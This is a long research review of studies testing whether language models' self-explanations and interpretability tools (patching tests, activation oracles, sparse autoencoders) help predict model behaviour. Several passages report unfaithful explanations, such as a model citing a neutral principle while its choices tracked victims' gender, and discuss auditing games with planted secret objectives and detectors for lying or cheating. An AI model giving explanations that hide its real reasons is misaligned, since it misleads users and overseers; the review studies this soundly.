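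For ALMANACS, ten people spent 40 hours each making predictions on five of the topics, using the same examples GPT-4 had seen. Overall, no type of explanation clearly improved on the control for people or GPT-4. But on hiring decisions, the model's own reasons and the lists of important words helped people and not GPT-4. GPT-4 was also more accurate than people on almost every topic, probably because it learned more from the ten examples. Mills and colleagues conclude that their benchmark is more likely to miss a real benefit to people than to show a false one.

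*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* also found that explanations made both people and models more accurate predictors. The gain varied by model, averaging about 31 percentage points for a weaker one and 15 for a stronger one, which predicted better without explanations. There is no obvious reason why people should gain as much as either model.

*ConSim* did not include a human study. It cites *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (2024), which used language models as participants in an existing user study, and reports that the models' results correlated highly with people's. It also acknowledges that there is no proof that people would rank the concept methods in the same order. Pruthi and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because attention-based marks helped their student networks but not their crowd workers.

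Together, the comparisons support using a language model to decide which explanation methods are worth testing on people. They don't show that its score estimates how much a person would benefit, and the model and people agree too weakly on single explanations for it to be used to pick out the good ones.

### Controls for an automated study

An automated study needs more than one baseline without explanations, as the simulators that scored above 0.7 show. One baseline should also leave out the examples of the target model's behaviour, to measure how well the simulator predicts from its own knowledge. Poché and colleagues recommend including many of the target model's errors and choosing tasks that are new or hard enough that the simulator can't easily solve them. Only errors specific to the target model are of much use, since simulators reproduced many of the others without help.

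False and empty explanations are also useful controls. If shuffled explanations help as much as real ones, the simulator is not responding to their content. However, shuffled explanations would not have exposed the problem with hidden class names, because shuffling destroys the link between the label and its meaning. Exposing that problem takes an explanation like classes-as-concepts, which reveals only the answer, and a real method should have to outperform it.

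When no explanation helps, researchers need a positive control: a target model whose rule they know, paired with an explanation they know is correct. The artificial model in ALMANACS was such a control. The control would be more convincing if the model's behaviour contradicted the simulator's default predictions on a familiar task, because the simulator would then have to follow the explanation to predict correctly.

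For descriptions of neurons and features, Chen recommends reporting the best score that a rule can reach on the same examples without the description. Researchers should also cut snippets at random positions and mark negative examples the same way as positive ones. Finally, they should report how well a simulator predicts differences between tokens within a passage, since it can raise its overall correlation just by recognising which passages activate the feature.

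The choice of simulator can change the result, as it did with Llama-3.1-8B, so Poché and colleagues advise using several and reporting each separately. They also recommend repeating the test on enough random samples and reporting the size and statistical significance of each gain. Because a language model can make thousands of predictions, even a gain too small to matter can be statistically significant. To show that an explanation helps people, a study needs some predictions from people, made on the same items and compared with the same baseline.

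## Do language models' explanations of themselves predict their behaviour?

Self-explanations are the easiest explanations to get, because a user only has to ask for one and needs no access to the model's internals. The user can also ask follow-up questions about anything unclear. But language models learn from human writing, including people's accounts of their own decisions, so a model can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. In most tests, self-explanations help simulators predict what a model will do, but the improvement is modest, and on some kinds of question they don't help.

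### Early results with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

GPT-4 once answered that it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, in Casablanca. It explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered that pork belly is not hard to find. Chen and colleagues used this case in 2023 to show that an explanation can be reasonable and still give readers a false idea of the model.

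"Do Models Explain Themselves?" tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two tasks. The models had to answer yes-or-no questions that each require several facts, and to judge which of two replies to a post people had preferred. Each model explained itself in two ways, by reasoning before it answered and by justifying its answer afterwards. For the factual questions, people used the explanations to predict the model's answers to new inputs. GPT-4 made these predictions for the preference task, because it agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another.

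On the factual questions, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. On the preference task, it was about 86% for GPT-3.5 and 92% for GPT-4. Chen and colleagues considered the results on the factual questions low, since guessing would be right half the time. They had expected reasoning written before the answer to be more precise than a justification written afterwards, but found no clear difference. The models gave the right answer less often on the preference task (67%, compared with 76%) even though precision was higher there, so being good at a task doesn't guarantee that a model can explain what it does.

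Chen and colleagues also asked people to rate how plausible the explanations were, then compared the ratings with precision across the four explanations of each question. The correlation was 0.01, and the rank correlation was 0.02. Different people's ratings of the same explanation correlated at 0.39, so disagreement between raters can't account for the low correlation with precision. Each explanation's precision came from only a few questions, which would weaken any real relationship, but nothing in the data suggests a strong one. Choosing the most plausible explanation therefore doesn't help a user find the one that best predicts the model's behaviour.

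### Summaries and medical advice

A simulator can guess a yes-or-no answer, but not the exact wording of a summary. So in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) split each explanation into separate points. They then gave the model a new input to which the explanation should apply, and measured precision as the share of those points that appeared in its output.

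In one example, a model advised a patient who had had a runny nose and sneezing for over three months. Its explanation contained three suggestions: examinations such as endoscopy, a test for bacterial infection, and rinsing the nose with saline. When a second patient described much the same symptoms, the model suggested an antihistamine, a saline spray and a humidifier. Only the saline matched, so the explanation's precision was one third.

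The study tested GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. Readers' expectations based on the models' explanations were reliable for news summaries, but much less so for medical advice. Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that the test may suit skill-based tasks better than knowledge-based ones. A summariser can apply the same approach to any article, whereas medical advice can change with a small difference in symptoms.

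Part of the contrast may have a simpler cause, which is that precision gives an explanation full credit even for what readers would expect without it. For example, one explanation in the summarisation task was that a summary should focus on the key event, which most readers would expect of any news summary. Like the 2023 study, this one had no baseline without explanations.

### Eighteen models and a baseline

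Mayne and colleagues added the baseline and tested much stronger models. Their 18 target models came from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The models answered questions from seven datasets, such as whether a patient has diabetes, whether an employee will soon leave, and whom a self-driving car should hit if it can't avoid a crash. They used 1,000 pairs of similar questions from each dataset. Five language models served as simulators, predicting the target model's answer to the second question in each pair.

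Explanations improved the predictions for all 18 models. The simulatability gain ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and the normalised gain (NSG) from 11.0% to 36.5%, so the most helpful model's explanations removed about a third of the simulators' errors. The table shows the smallest and largest model tested in each family. Its last column gives the share of pairs that all five simulators got wrong even with the explanation.

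| Target model | Accuracy without explanation (%) | Accuracy with explanation (%) | NSG (%) | All simulators wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 35.6 | 7.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8 | 70.1 | 17.5 | 12.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5 | 79.5 | 32.8 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0 | 79.5 | 26.8 | 8.8 |
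| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6 | 82.4 | 30.8 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 | 7.8 |

Very small models explain themselves badly, but beyond a modest size, extra capability doesn't seem to help. In the Qwen family, NSG rose with every increase in size. The GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed no clear trend, and Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, had the highest NSG of all. Longer reasoning had no detectable effect on GPT-5.2's NSG and a slight effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

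The explanations helped partly by correcting a bias in the simulators, which too often predicted that the target models would change their answers. When a target model gave the same answer to both questions, the simulator Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time without the explanation and 20.4% of the time with it. An explanation could have this effect just by making the first answer seem more settled, without describing how the model reaches its answers. This may account for much of the benefit, since explanations from other models that had given the same answer helped almost as much as the model's own.

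### Where the explanations fail

NSG varied widely by subject, averaging 42.8% on the diabetes questions and 6.0% on the car-crash dilemmas. For the two smallest Qwen models and all four Gemma models, explanations made predictions on the dilemmas significantly worse, and Gemma 3 12B had an NSG of −30.4%. Scores were also low on a separate set of questions about social stereotypes, at 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B.

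Mayne and colleagues point out that *Walk the Talk?* (2025) had also found explanations to be less faithful on ethical questions, using a different method. That study measured which concepts in a question most affected a model's answer, and checked whether the model's explanation mentioned them.

One of the dilemmas shows how an explanation can mislead. A car would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. In the second version the genders were swapped, and GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. The men died both times, so the victims' gender predicts both choices, while the stated principle predicts only the first. The models answered each question only once, so chance could have produced the reversal, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly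 on this dilemma.

Mayne and colleagues call a case "highly misleading" when every simulator makes the wrong prediction. The label is a little too strong for the figures in the table, because the simulators might have got some of those pairs wrong without the explanation too. Still, using several simulators is clearly no safeguard, since they all made the same mistake on 6% to 15% of pairs.

Highly misleading explanations of income predictions were no more common overall when the two questions differed in race, sex or age, which would be objectionable reasons for a prediction. They were more common when education or occupation differed, and in the breast cancer data they were 1.83 times as common when radiotherapy differed. Models did leave out objectionable reasons in individual cases. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its prediction of a person's income when race and marital status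 changed, but its explanation mentioned neither. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble putting complicated judgements into words. They leave open whether the results would hold for a model with a reason to hide its reasoning, which the models in these tasks didn't clearly have.

A model's stated confidence gives some indication of how much its explanation will help predict its behaviour. Explanations raised the simulators' accuracy by 11.9 points when the target model's stated confidence in its answer was high, 10.2 points when it was medium and 4.5 points when it was low. Oddly, the answers were no more likely to be correct when confidence was high.

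### Human readers become more confident than accurate

The simulators in that study were all language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* also tested 28 people. They saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a follow-up, first without its explanation and then with it.

The researchers produced seven sets of follow-ups, each by a different method, to see whether the method affected the results. Three language models wrote one set each, and the other four sets each came from a specific kind of edit. The table shows how often people predicted correctly on 100 questions from each set.

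| How the follow-up differed | Example | Without explanation (%) | With explanation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | | 56 | 54 |
| Written by GPT-4 | | 46 | 47 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | | 58 | 58 |
| Changed an assumption | France has a president instead of a king | 36 | 40 |
| Added context | The animal is a large wild tiger | 76 | 82 |
| Replaced a term | "A car" becomes "a sports car" | 76 | 80 |
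| Changed a quantity | "All birds" becomes "some birds" | 82 | 84 |

With the explanations, overall accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Chance or practice could easily produce a difference that small. But the explanations raised participants' average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

Participants also wrote down how they had made each prediction. Their notes suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion that also decided the answer to the follow-up question. One explanation mentioned that free school lunches go to eligible students, and a participant used this to work out GPT-4's answer about who is guaranteed a lunch. Explanations were less useful when the follow-up introduced a condition they hadn't covered. GPT-4 had explained that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align", and a participant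 couldn't tell whether the new condition would change the answer. Some explanations distracted participants. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, which led a participant to the wrong prediction about police officers.

The two language models used as simulators gained far more from explanations than people did. The researchers separately recorded how often these simulators made a guess, so some of the gain may come from answering more questions. On the questions that people also answered, a language model's prediction matched the human one about 60% of the time, with or without explanations, which is not much better than chance for yes-or-no questions.

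The kind of follow-up on which explanations helped most also depended on the simulator. For the weaker simulator, it was usually one that replaced a term. For the stronger simulator, follow-ups that changed a quantity were among those with the largest gains. Follow-ups that added context left it little room to improve, because it already predicted 63% of those answers without an explanation. A researcher could therefore make the same explanations look more or less useful by choosing different follow-ups.

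### Are a model's own words better than a highlighted sentence?

Hong and Roth compared self-explanations with feature attributions turned into plain statements. Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. The study used 1,204 pairs of questions. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of answers that GPT-5 mini predicted exactly.

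| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| That sentence and its most influential word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Justification after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution results reworded by GPT-4o mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

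A model's reasoning seems to predict its behaviour best, followed by the sentence that most influenced its answer. But GPT-5 mini, the simulator, was not shown the passage, so any explanation that quoted or described the passage also gave the simulator facts that the target model already had.

One sentence in a passage, for example, says that Arthur Woolf invented a method of reducing heating and cooling in 1804 and patented an engine in 1805. A simulator that reads the whole sentence can answer a question about 1804. The reworded version keeps only the engine and the patent, because the original question was about those. This could explain why rewording removed most of the benefit. Hong and Roth take that loss as evidence that fluent writing doesn't make an explanation more useful.

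Other results suggest that much of the gain came from information about the passage. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average, about three-quarters as much as it improved predictions of Llama's own answers. Reasoning had no such advantage in the studies where simulators could see the full question. Chen and colleagues found it about as helpful as later justifications, as did the study with 28 people when it used language models as simulators. Mayne and colleagues found that the Qwen models' reasoning was less helpful than the explanations they wrote for users, perhaps because it was five times as long.

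The missing passage may not account for all of the benefit. A randomly chosen sentence added only 4.5 points when GPT-5 mini predicted Llama's answers, much less than the most influential sentence added. Hong and Roth also trained small student models on the target models' answers, with and without explanations. These students saw the passages, and reasoning was the only kind of explanation that consistently improved their predictions.

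### Asking a model what would change its answer

A language model can also explain a decision by describing an edit to the input that would have changed it. Suppose a model refuses a loan to an applicant who earns 24,000, but would approve the same application at 30,000. If asked what would have changed its decision, it might answer "an income of 90,000", which is true, but the applicant learns very little from it. If asked for the smallest change that would work, it might answer "an income of 25,000" and then refuse that application too.

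*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), an earlier paper that Mayne co-wrote, tested whether several language models could edit an input so that their own answer would change. Their edits usually worked but were much larger than necessary. When asked for a minimal edit, the models usually made one too small to change the answer. To do well, a model has to predict how it would respond to the edited input. The models did not attempt this on their own, and their results did not improve significantly when the researchers told them to.

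Larger models now do better. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), their edits more often changed the models' own decisions and targeted the evidence that people considered important. A prompt that used rationales to guide the edits made them smaller and more like human ones, but also less accurate, because they were less likely to change the model's decision.

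*Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) used a less demanding test on eight Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Each model named three features as the most important to its answer, and the researchers altered the input to see whether those features were necessary for the answer or sufficient to preserve it. Higher-ranked features generally had larger effects. A model may therefore be able to identify roughly which factors matter, but not how far each one would have to move to change its answer.

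### Does an explanation contain enough to determine the answer?

In *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026) set a higher standard, calling an explanation sufficient if it contains enough information to account for the model's output. To test this, they have a model answer a question and explain its answer. The same model then reads the explanation and writes other inputs that could have led to the same explanation. It answers these new inputs, and the researchers compare its answers with the original one.

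Nguyen and colleagues tested whether models' explanations were sufficient to account for their decisions. For example, if a model explains that it refused a loan because the applicant's income was low, it has to write other applications from people with low incomes and then decide on those. If it approves some of them, something besides low income must have contributed to the first refusal. The explanations were generally insufficient, even though the models wrote the test inputs themselves, which Nguyen and colleagues consider a favourable setting. Sufficiency was only weakly related to a model's size or accuracy.

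They also proved that sufficiency can depend on which inputs the test includes. Suppose the loan model refuses low earners only if they live in certain postcodes. "Low income" is enough to determine the decision at a branch where all the low earners live in those postcodes, but not at one where they live all over the city, even though the model and its explanation are the same. The test therefore needs a stated source of inputs, and an explanation that fails on inputs written by the model could still pass on real ones.

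### Why the tests reach different verdicts

Chen and colleagues considered a precision of about 80% low, while Mayne and colleagues argued in favour of self-explanations when most of their simulators were also about 80% accurate with them. The figures aren't directly comparable because the models and questions were different, but the verdicts differ mainly because the two groups used different standards. Chen and colleagues judged how far explanations fell short of perfect prediction, while Mayne and colleagues compared them with the roughly 70% accuracy that simulators achieved without explanations. The sufficiency test resembles Chen and colleagues' standard. An explanation that removes a third of a reader's errors is helpful, but it leaves out whatever would have prevented the rest.

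The tests also require different kinds of knowledge. A simulator that reads that low income led to a refusal can predict that a much richer applicant will do better, without knowing that the cut-off is 30,000. A model that has to propose the smallest edit that changes the decision needs to know the cut-off. Because Mayne and colleagues grouped numbers into bands, their simulators rarely had to know exactly where a decision would change. Their test was also predictive, whereas asking for an edit is an intervention test.

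Some failed predictions may have little to do with the explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model's answer can change when spacing or punctuation changes, or when the model is simply run again. So if a test edits a question and the answer changes, the edit's meaning may not be the reason. This randomness makes every explanation look worse when the standard is perfect prediction. It affects a simulatability gain less, because it lowers accuracy both with and without the explanation. The paper also notes that asking a model to explain itself may change the decision it is explaining, which is a problem for both measures.

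## Can a look inside a model forecast its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs?

A self-explanation can contain only what the model can put into words. Researchers who can read a model's activations have more evidence, and Barez and colleagues list predicting behaviour among the aims of mechanistic interpretability, alongside evaluating and controlling it. Progress on prediction has been limited. Lee and colleagues rated four families of methods on whether their claims are predictive, and gave sparse autoencoders and probes a "maybe" and attention and concept bottleneck models a "no". They cite a feature that researchers had linked to refusing requests in chat conversations, but that failed to generalise to ordinary web text.

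Two studies have directly tested whether information from inside a model improves predictions, with opposite results. Huang and colleagues could often tell from a model's internals whether its answers to altered questions were right. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found in *Would This Change Your Answer?* that three popular tools for reading activations did not help predict how a model would respond to an edited prompt.

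### Is the model still using its usual method?

Huang and colleagues chose tasks for which earlier research had identified at least part of the algorithm that models use. In one task, Llama 3 8B has to name the country a city is in, and the algorithm has a variable for the country. The researchers kept the ordinary questions that the model answered correctly and ran distributed alignment search (DAS) on pairs of them to find the part of the activations that holds this variable.

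They reasoned that a model that answers reliably must compute its answers systematically. If the same variable still controls the answer when the question looks different, the answer is probably right. Otherwise, the model has computed the answer in some other way and is more likely to be wrong.

They proposed two ways to check this. The first is a patching test, which they call counterfactual simulation, although it has nothing to do with the simulator's task of the same name. Suppose the question about Lyon is in Japanese, and the model answers "France". The researchers copy the country variable from that run into runs on Nairobi, Lima, Oslo and Hanoi, all of which the model gets right in English. If all four runs now produce "France", the score is 1. If two of them still produce "Kenya" and "Peru", it is 0.5. In general:

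score(x) = (1/k) × Σ 1[Net(bᵢ, L ← x) = Net(x)]

Here x is the new input, b₁ to bₖ are the familiar inputs and L is the location of the variable. The bracket equals 1 when the patched run gives the same answer that the model gave to x.

The second method, *value probing*, needs no patching once the researchers have located the variable. They train a linear classifier on familiar inputs to predict the variable's value from the model's activations, and use the probability it assigns to the most likely value as the score. If the activations for Lyon fall halfway between those typical of France and Belgium, the score will be low. Neither method needs examples of wrong answers, which can be scarce when a model is usually right.

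### Results on altered questions

The five tasks were naming a country, picking out the name that appears only once in a sentence, judging whether a price lies between two limits, answering multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, and obeying an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books. Huang and colleagues altered each task in two ways without changing what the model had to do. The altered inputs were unlike those used to find the variable, but the model may have seen similar ones in training. The researchers chose changes that caused more mistakes. Rewording the name task, for example, reduced the model's accuracy from 98% to 71%.

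They compared their methods with two common ways of predicting whether an answer is right. One is the model's *confidence*, the probability it gives its own answer. The other is a *correctness probe*, a classifier trained to use the model's activations, here on the last token of the prompt, to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They scored each method by *AUC-ROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows six of the ten altered settings, with the best variant of confidence and of the patching test in each.

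| Change to the input | Confidence | Correctness probe | Patching test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in another currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Chinese poets' names instead of common US names | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| City question in Japanese | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| City question after two examples from one country | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Exam question with a distracting extra option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
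| Harry Potter question reworded | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

The patching test did best in eight of the ten settings and improved average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. The probe's results show that a test on familiar inputs can be misleading. With prices in dollars, the probe scored 0.96 and the patching test 0.91, but with a different currency symbol, the probe fell to 0.63 and the patching test only to 0.86. Confidence also became less informative as the questions got harder for the model. When the researchers varied the country in the city examples, the model's accuracy ranged from 89% to 72%. The best score using confidence fell from 0.93 to 0.74 over that range, while the patching test's score stayed above 0.9.

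This is a forecast in a limited sense, because it concerns whether an answer is right, not what the answer will be, and the patching test begins after the model has answered the new question. The test also relies on interventions, although they change the runs on familiar inputs and don't reveal the correct answer to the new one. The study therefore doesn't show that reading a description of the algorithm would help a person predict the model's behaviour.

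The patching test should also miss mistakes that come from the usual mechanism. If the model had learned that Lyon is in Belgium, the patched runs would all produce "Belgium", and the test would give the wrong answer a perfect score.

Someone must also know roughly how the model does the task. The MMLU questions range from abstract algebra to international law and share only the step of choosing an option. On unaltered MMLU questions, confidence did slightly better than the patching test (0.81 against 0.79). Huang and colleagues reply that even partial knowledge of a mechanism improved many of their predictions, and that automated methods may eventually identify the algorithms models use.

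### The same methods on computer code

In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) tried both methods on a less tidy task. Two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote programs and then judged whether each was correct, answering only "yes" or "no". Their balanced accuracy was only 57% to 74%. The researchers located the variable that controlled the verdict and used it to predict whether the verdict was right.

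For Qwen3-Coder, the two methods worked fairly well across programming languages. When the researchers fitted them on programs in one language and tested them on another, both had an average AUC-ROC of 0.73, compared with 0.67 for a correctness probe and 0.64 for confidence. For gpt-oss, neither was significantly better than the best ordinary method.

The methods did worse when the kind of problem changed. The researchers fitted them on algorithmic puzzles and tested them on practical tasks that use software libraries. For Qwen3-Coder, the patching test scored 0.45 and value probing scored 0.49, no better than guessing.

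Even the success with programming languages came mostly from identifying the problems on which Qwen3-Coder tended to judge badly. Among programs written for the same problem, both methods scored about 0.62, the same as the correctness probe. A user could use either method to decide which problems need proper testing, but it would help little in deciding which of ten verdicts on one problem to trust.

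Campos and colleagues also examined which part of the procedure was useful. For Qwen3-Coder, value probing did as well as the patching test, which needed 16 extra runs per program, so patching added nothing. The location probed mattered, because value probes on random parts of the activations, equal in size, scored only 0.48 to 0.61.

A location that controls a verdict may still be a poor predictor of whether the verdict is right. In three of gpt-oss's layers, swapping the variable had the intended effect more than 90% of the time, but value probes there were close to chance when the language changed. The probes did better in two earlier layers, where the swap worked only 54% to 64% of the time. Huang and colleagues had noticed a milder version of this, in which locations with higher interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) were generally better predictors, but the relationship disappeared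 as IIA approached 100%. They suggest that a model may compute some early variables just as easily when it goes on to make a mistake.

### Predicting what an edit will do

Karvonen and colleagues instead ask whether a particular edit to the prompt would have changed a model's odd behaviour in a given conversation. They built a pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to produce such questions from ordinary use.

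In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 up to, but not including, the first value, then adds the second. So randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma's output gave the range as 2 to 9.

CHIVE collects 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses, picks out unexpected behaviour and investigates it by editing the prompt, usually 10 to 15 times. The target model writes 30 new responses to each edited prompt, and another language model counts how many show the behaviour. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses to the original prompt. When Claude renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made it in only one. With the names "upper" and "lower", it made the mistake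 in 17, and with the rest of the script removed, in 28. Claude concluded that the names "max" and "min" had misled Gemma into treating the parameters as the limits of the range.

Karvonen and colleagues base the answer key on the measured effects of the edits rather than on these conclusions, many of which are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Each test item is a claim that an edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They label the claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and leave out anything in between. Renaming the parameters changed Gemma's error rate by 83 points, so a claim about that edit is true. A claim about removing the rest of the script would be false, since the rate changed by only about 6 points. False claims are hard to dismiss because each was a hypothesis the investigator thought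 worth testing.

The researchers also removed claims with vague mechanisms, edits that changed several things at once, or results they could not reproduce. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about a smaller model, Qwen3 8B.

### Three tools that did not help

Claude Opus 4.8 was the main simulator. It read the original conversation and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In the control condition, it had no other information. In the other conditions, it could make up to five calls to one of three tools that read the target model's activations.

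An *activation oracle* is a fine-tuned copy of the target model that answers questions in English about activations placed in its prompt. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the oracle is trained on questions with known answers, such as what a hidden instruction contained or which words came next. A *natural-language autoencoder* (NLA) gives a short English description of the activation on a chosen token. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) splits the activation into features, and the simulator saw descriptions of the 15 most active ones.

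The simulator was not allowed to edit the prompt or the activations, because otherwise it could have run the experiment, or something close to it, instead of predicting the result. The table shows the AUC-ROC for claims about Gemma, including repeats of the test with two other simulators.

| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
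| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any simulator's predictions, and the NLA and SAE made Gemini's significantly worse. To look for a benefit, Karvonen and colleagues doubled both the number of tool calls and the number of tokens that the NLA and SAE described in each call, and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool. They also restored the claims they had filtered out, and repeated the test on Qwen3 8B with and without reasoning. None of this changed the result. Easy claims don't explain it either, because the tools were no more useful on claims the simulator was unsure about.

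The tools did affect the simulator's predictions. The NLA changed Opus's answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually to a prediction that the edit would have no effect. Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

A description that sounds accurate can still mislead. In one example, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch but didn't name a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated function. The NLA's descriptions of Gemma's activations mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one, so Opus predicted that changing the default would make no difference. In fact Gemma had copied the default, and changing it stopped Gemma from choosing that channel. Without the NLA, Opus had leaned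 slightly towards the right answer.

The descriptions usually covered both the part of the prompt being edited and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. Another language model searched the NLA's output for explicit statements that one caused the other, and found them for 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). Searching the descriptions of every token, not just those the simulator had chosen, raised this to 1.2%. Vaguer hints appeared more often, for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. But combining them with the simulator's original predictions improved AUC-ROC by only 0.001, so nearly everything useful in them was already apparent from the conversation.

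*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) later tested activation oracles and other methods of detecting whether Qwen3.6-27B had lied, cheated on a coding task or changed its opinion to please a user. Activation oracles had an average AUC-ROC of 0.796, compared with 0.828 for a more capable outside model that read only the transcript. Most of these tests concerned what the model had already done, so they don't repeat the CHIVE experiment, but they also suggest that reading the text is a hard baseline to beat.

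### Why the same tools can find planted quirks

Karvonen and colleagues chose these tools because several studies had found that tools of this kind helped auditors in *auditing games*. In the usual version, researchers fine-tune a model to have a hidden quirk, such as a secret objective, and an auditor tries to discover it.

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow behaviour often leaves a conspicuous trace in its activations. For example, when researchers have trained a model to keep a secret word, an auditor can look at which concepts are active just as the model begins to reply and pick out one unrelated to the prompt. Gemma's mistake about randomNum left no such clue. It was caused by the words "max" and "min", which were among many other details in a 50-line script. The simulator had to work out which of these details mattered, and a list of active concepts isn't enough to determine that.

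The scoring is also more forgiving in some auditing tests. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), a language model judges how relevant an activation oracle's description is to the planted quirk. A description can score well by mentioning the right subject, even if nobody could use it to predict when the quirk will appear. Some of these tests also apply the tool to the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations. This isolates what the fine-tuning added, but no such comparison is available for a mistake that a model makes in ordinary use.

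Supporters of these tools often recommend them as a source of hypotheses that researchers can test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that researchers most need help coming up with hypotheses when the behaviour is already known. They took four published cases in which an NLA had pointed researchers to a cause, and gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour. In every case, both models named the cause among their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Four cases are a small sample, and causes may seem more obvious once someone knows what to include in the description. Karvonen and colleagues accept that the tools can still help suggest what a fine-tuned model's quirk might be, or scan many transcripts for anything unusual.

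### Why the two studies got different results

The patching test and the CHIVE tools read activations from different inputs. Huang and colleagues examined the model's activations on the new question, which could reflect any disruption caused by the Japanese text or the unfamiliar currency. The CHIVE tools read activations only from the original conversation, so the simulator had to infer how the model would process the changed prompt to predict what would happen after "max" became "a". Predicting from the original input alone is closer to what users want from an explanation.

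Huang and colleagues also knew much more about where to look in the model. They had an algorithm for each task and thousands of examples for locating a single variable, on which every new question in the task depended. In CHIVE, almost every behaviour has its own cause, and nobody tells the simulator which tokens or features are relevant. Other successful forecasts have also come from narrow settings. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, for example, used attention patterns to predict which rule small models would follow on unseen data.

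The baselines differ as well. The CHIVE tools had to improve on a strong language model that had read the whole conversation and was already predicting well. Huang and colleagues compared their methods only with signals from the target model, not with a more capable model that read the question and the answer. Such a model would probably notice that Lyon is not in Belgium, so their methods are more likely to be valuable on tasks where no outside reader can tell whether the answer is right.

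### Could a different tool do better?

Karvonen and colleagues don't know how well the best possible simulator would do on their test. The effects of some edits may be impossible to predict without trying them, so an AUC-ROC of 0.81 could be close to the limit or well below it. This uncertainty doesn't affect the comparison between the tools and the baseline, but it makes the lack of improvement harder to interpret.

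All three tools also describe activations. The link between a cause and a behaviour may be visible only in the network's weights or circuits, which determine how one activation leads to another. Or the activations may contain the link but the tools fail to report it, in which case better training could help.

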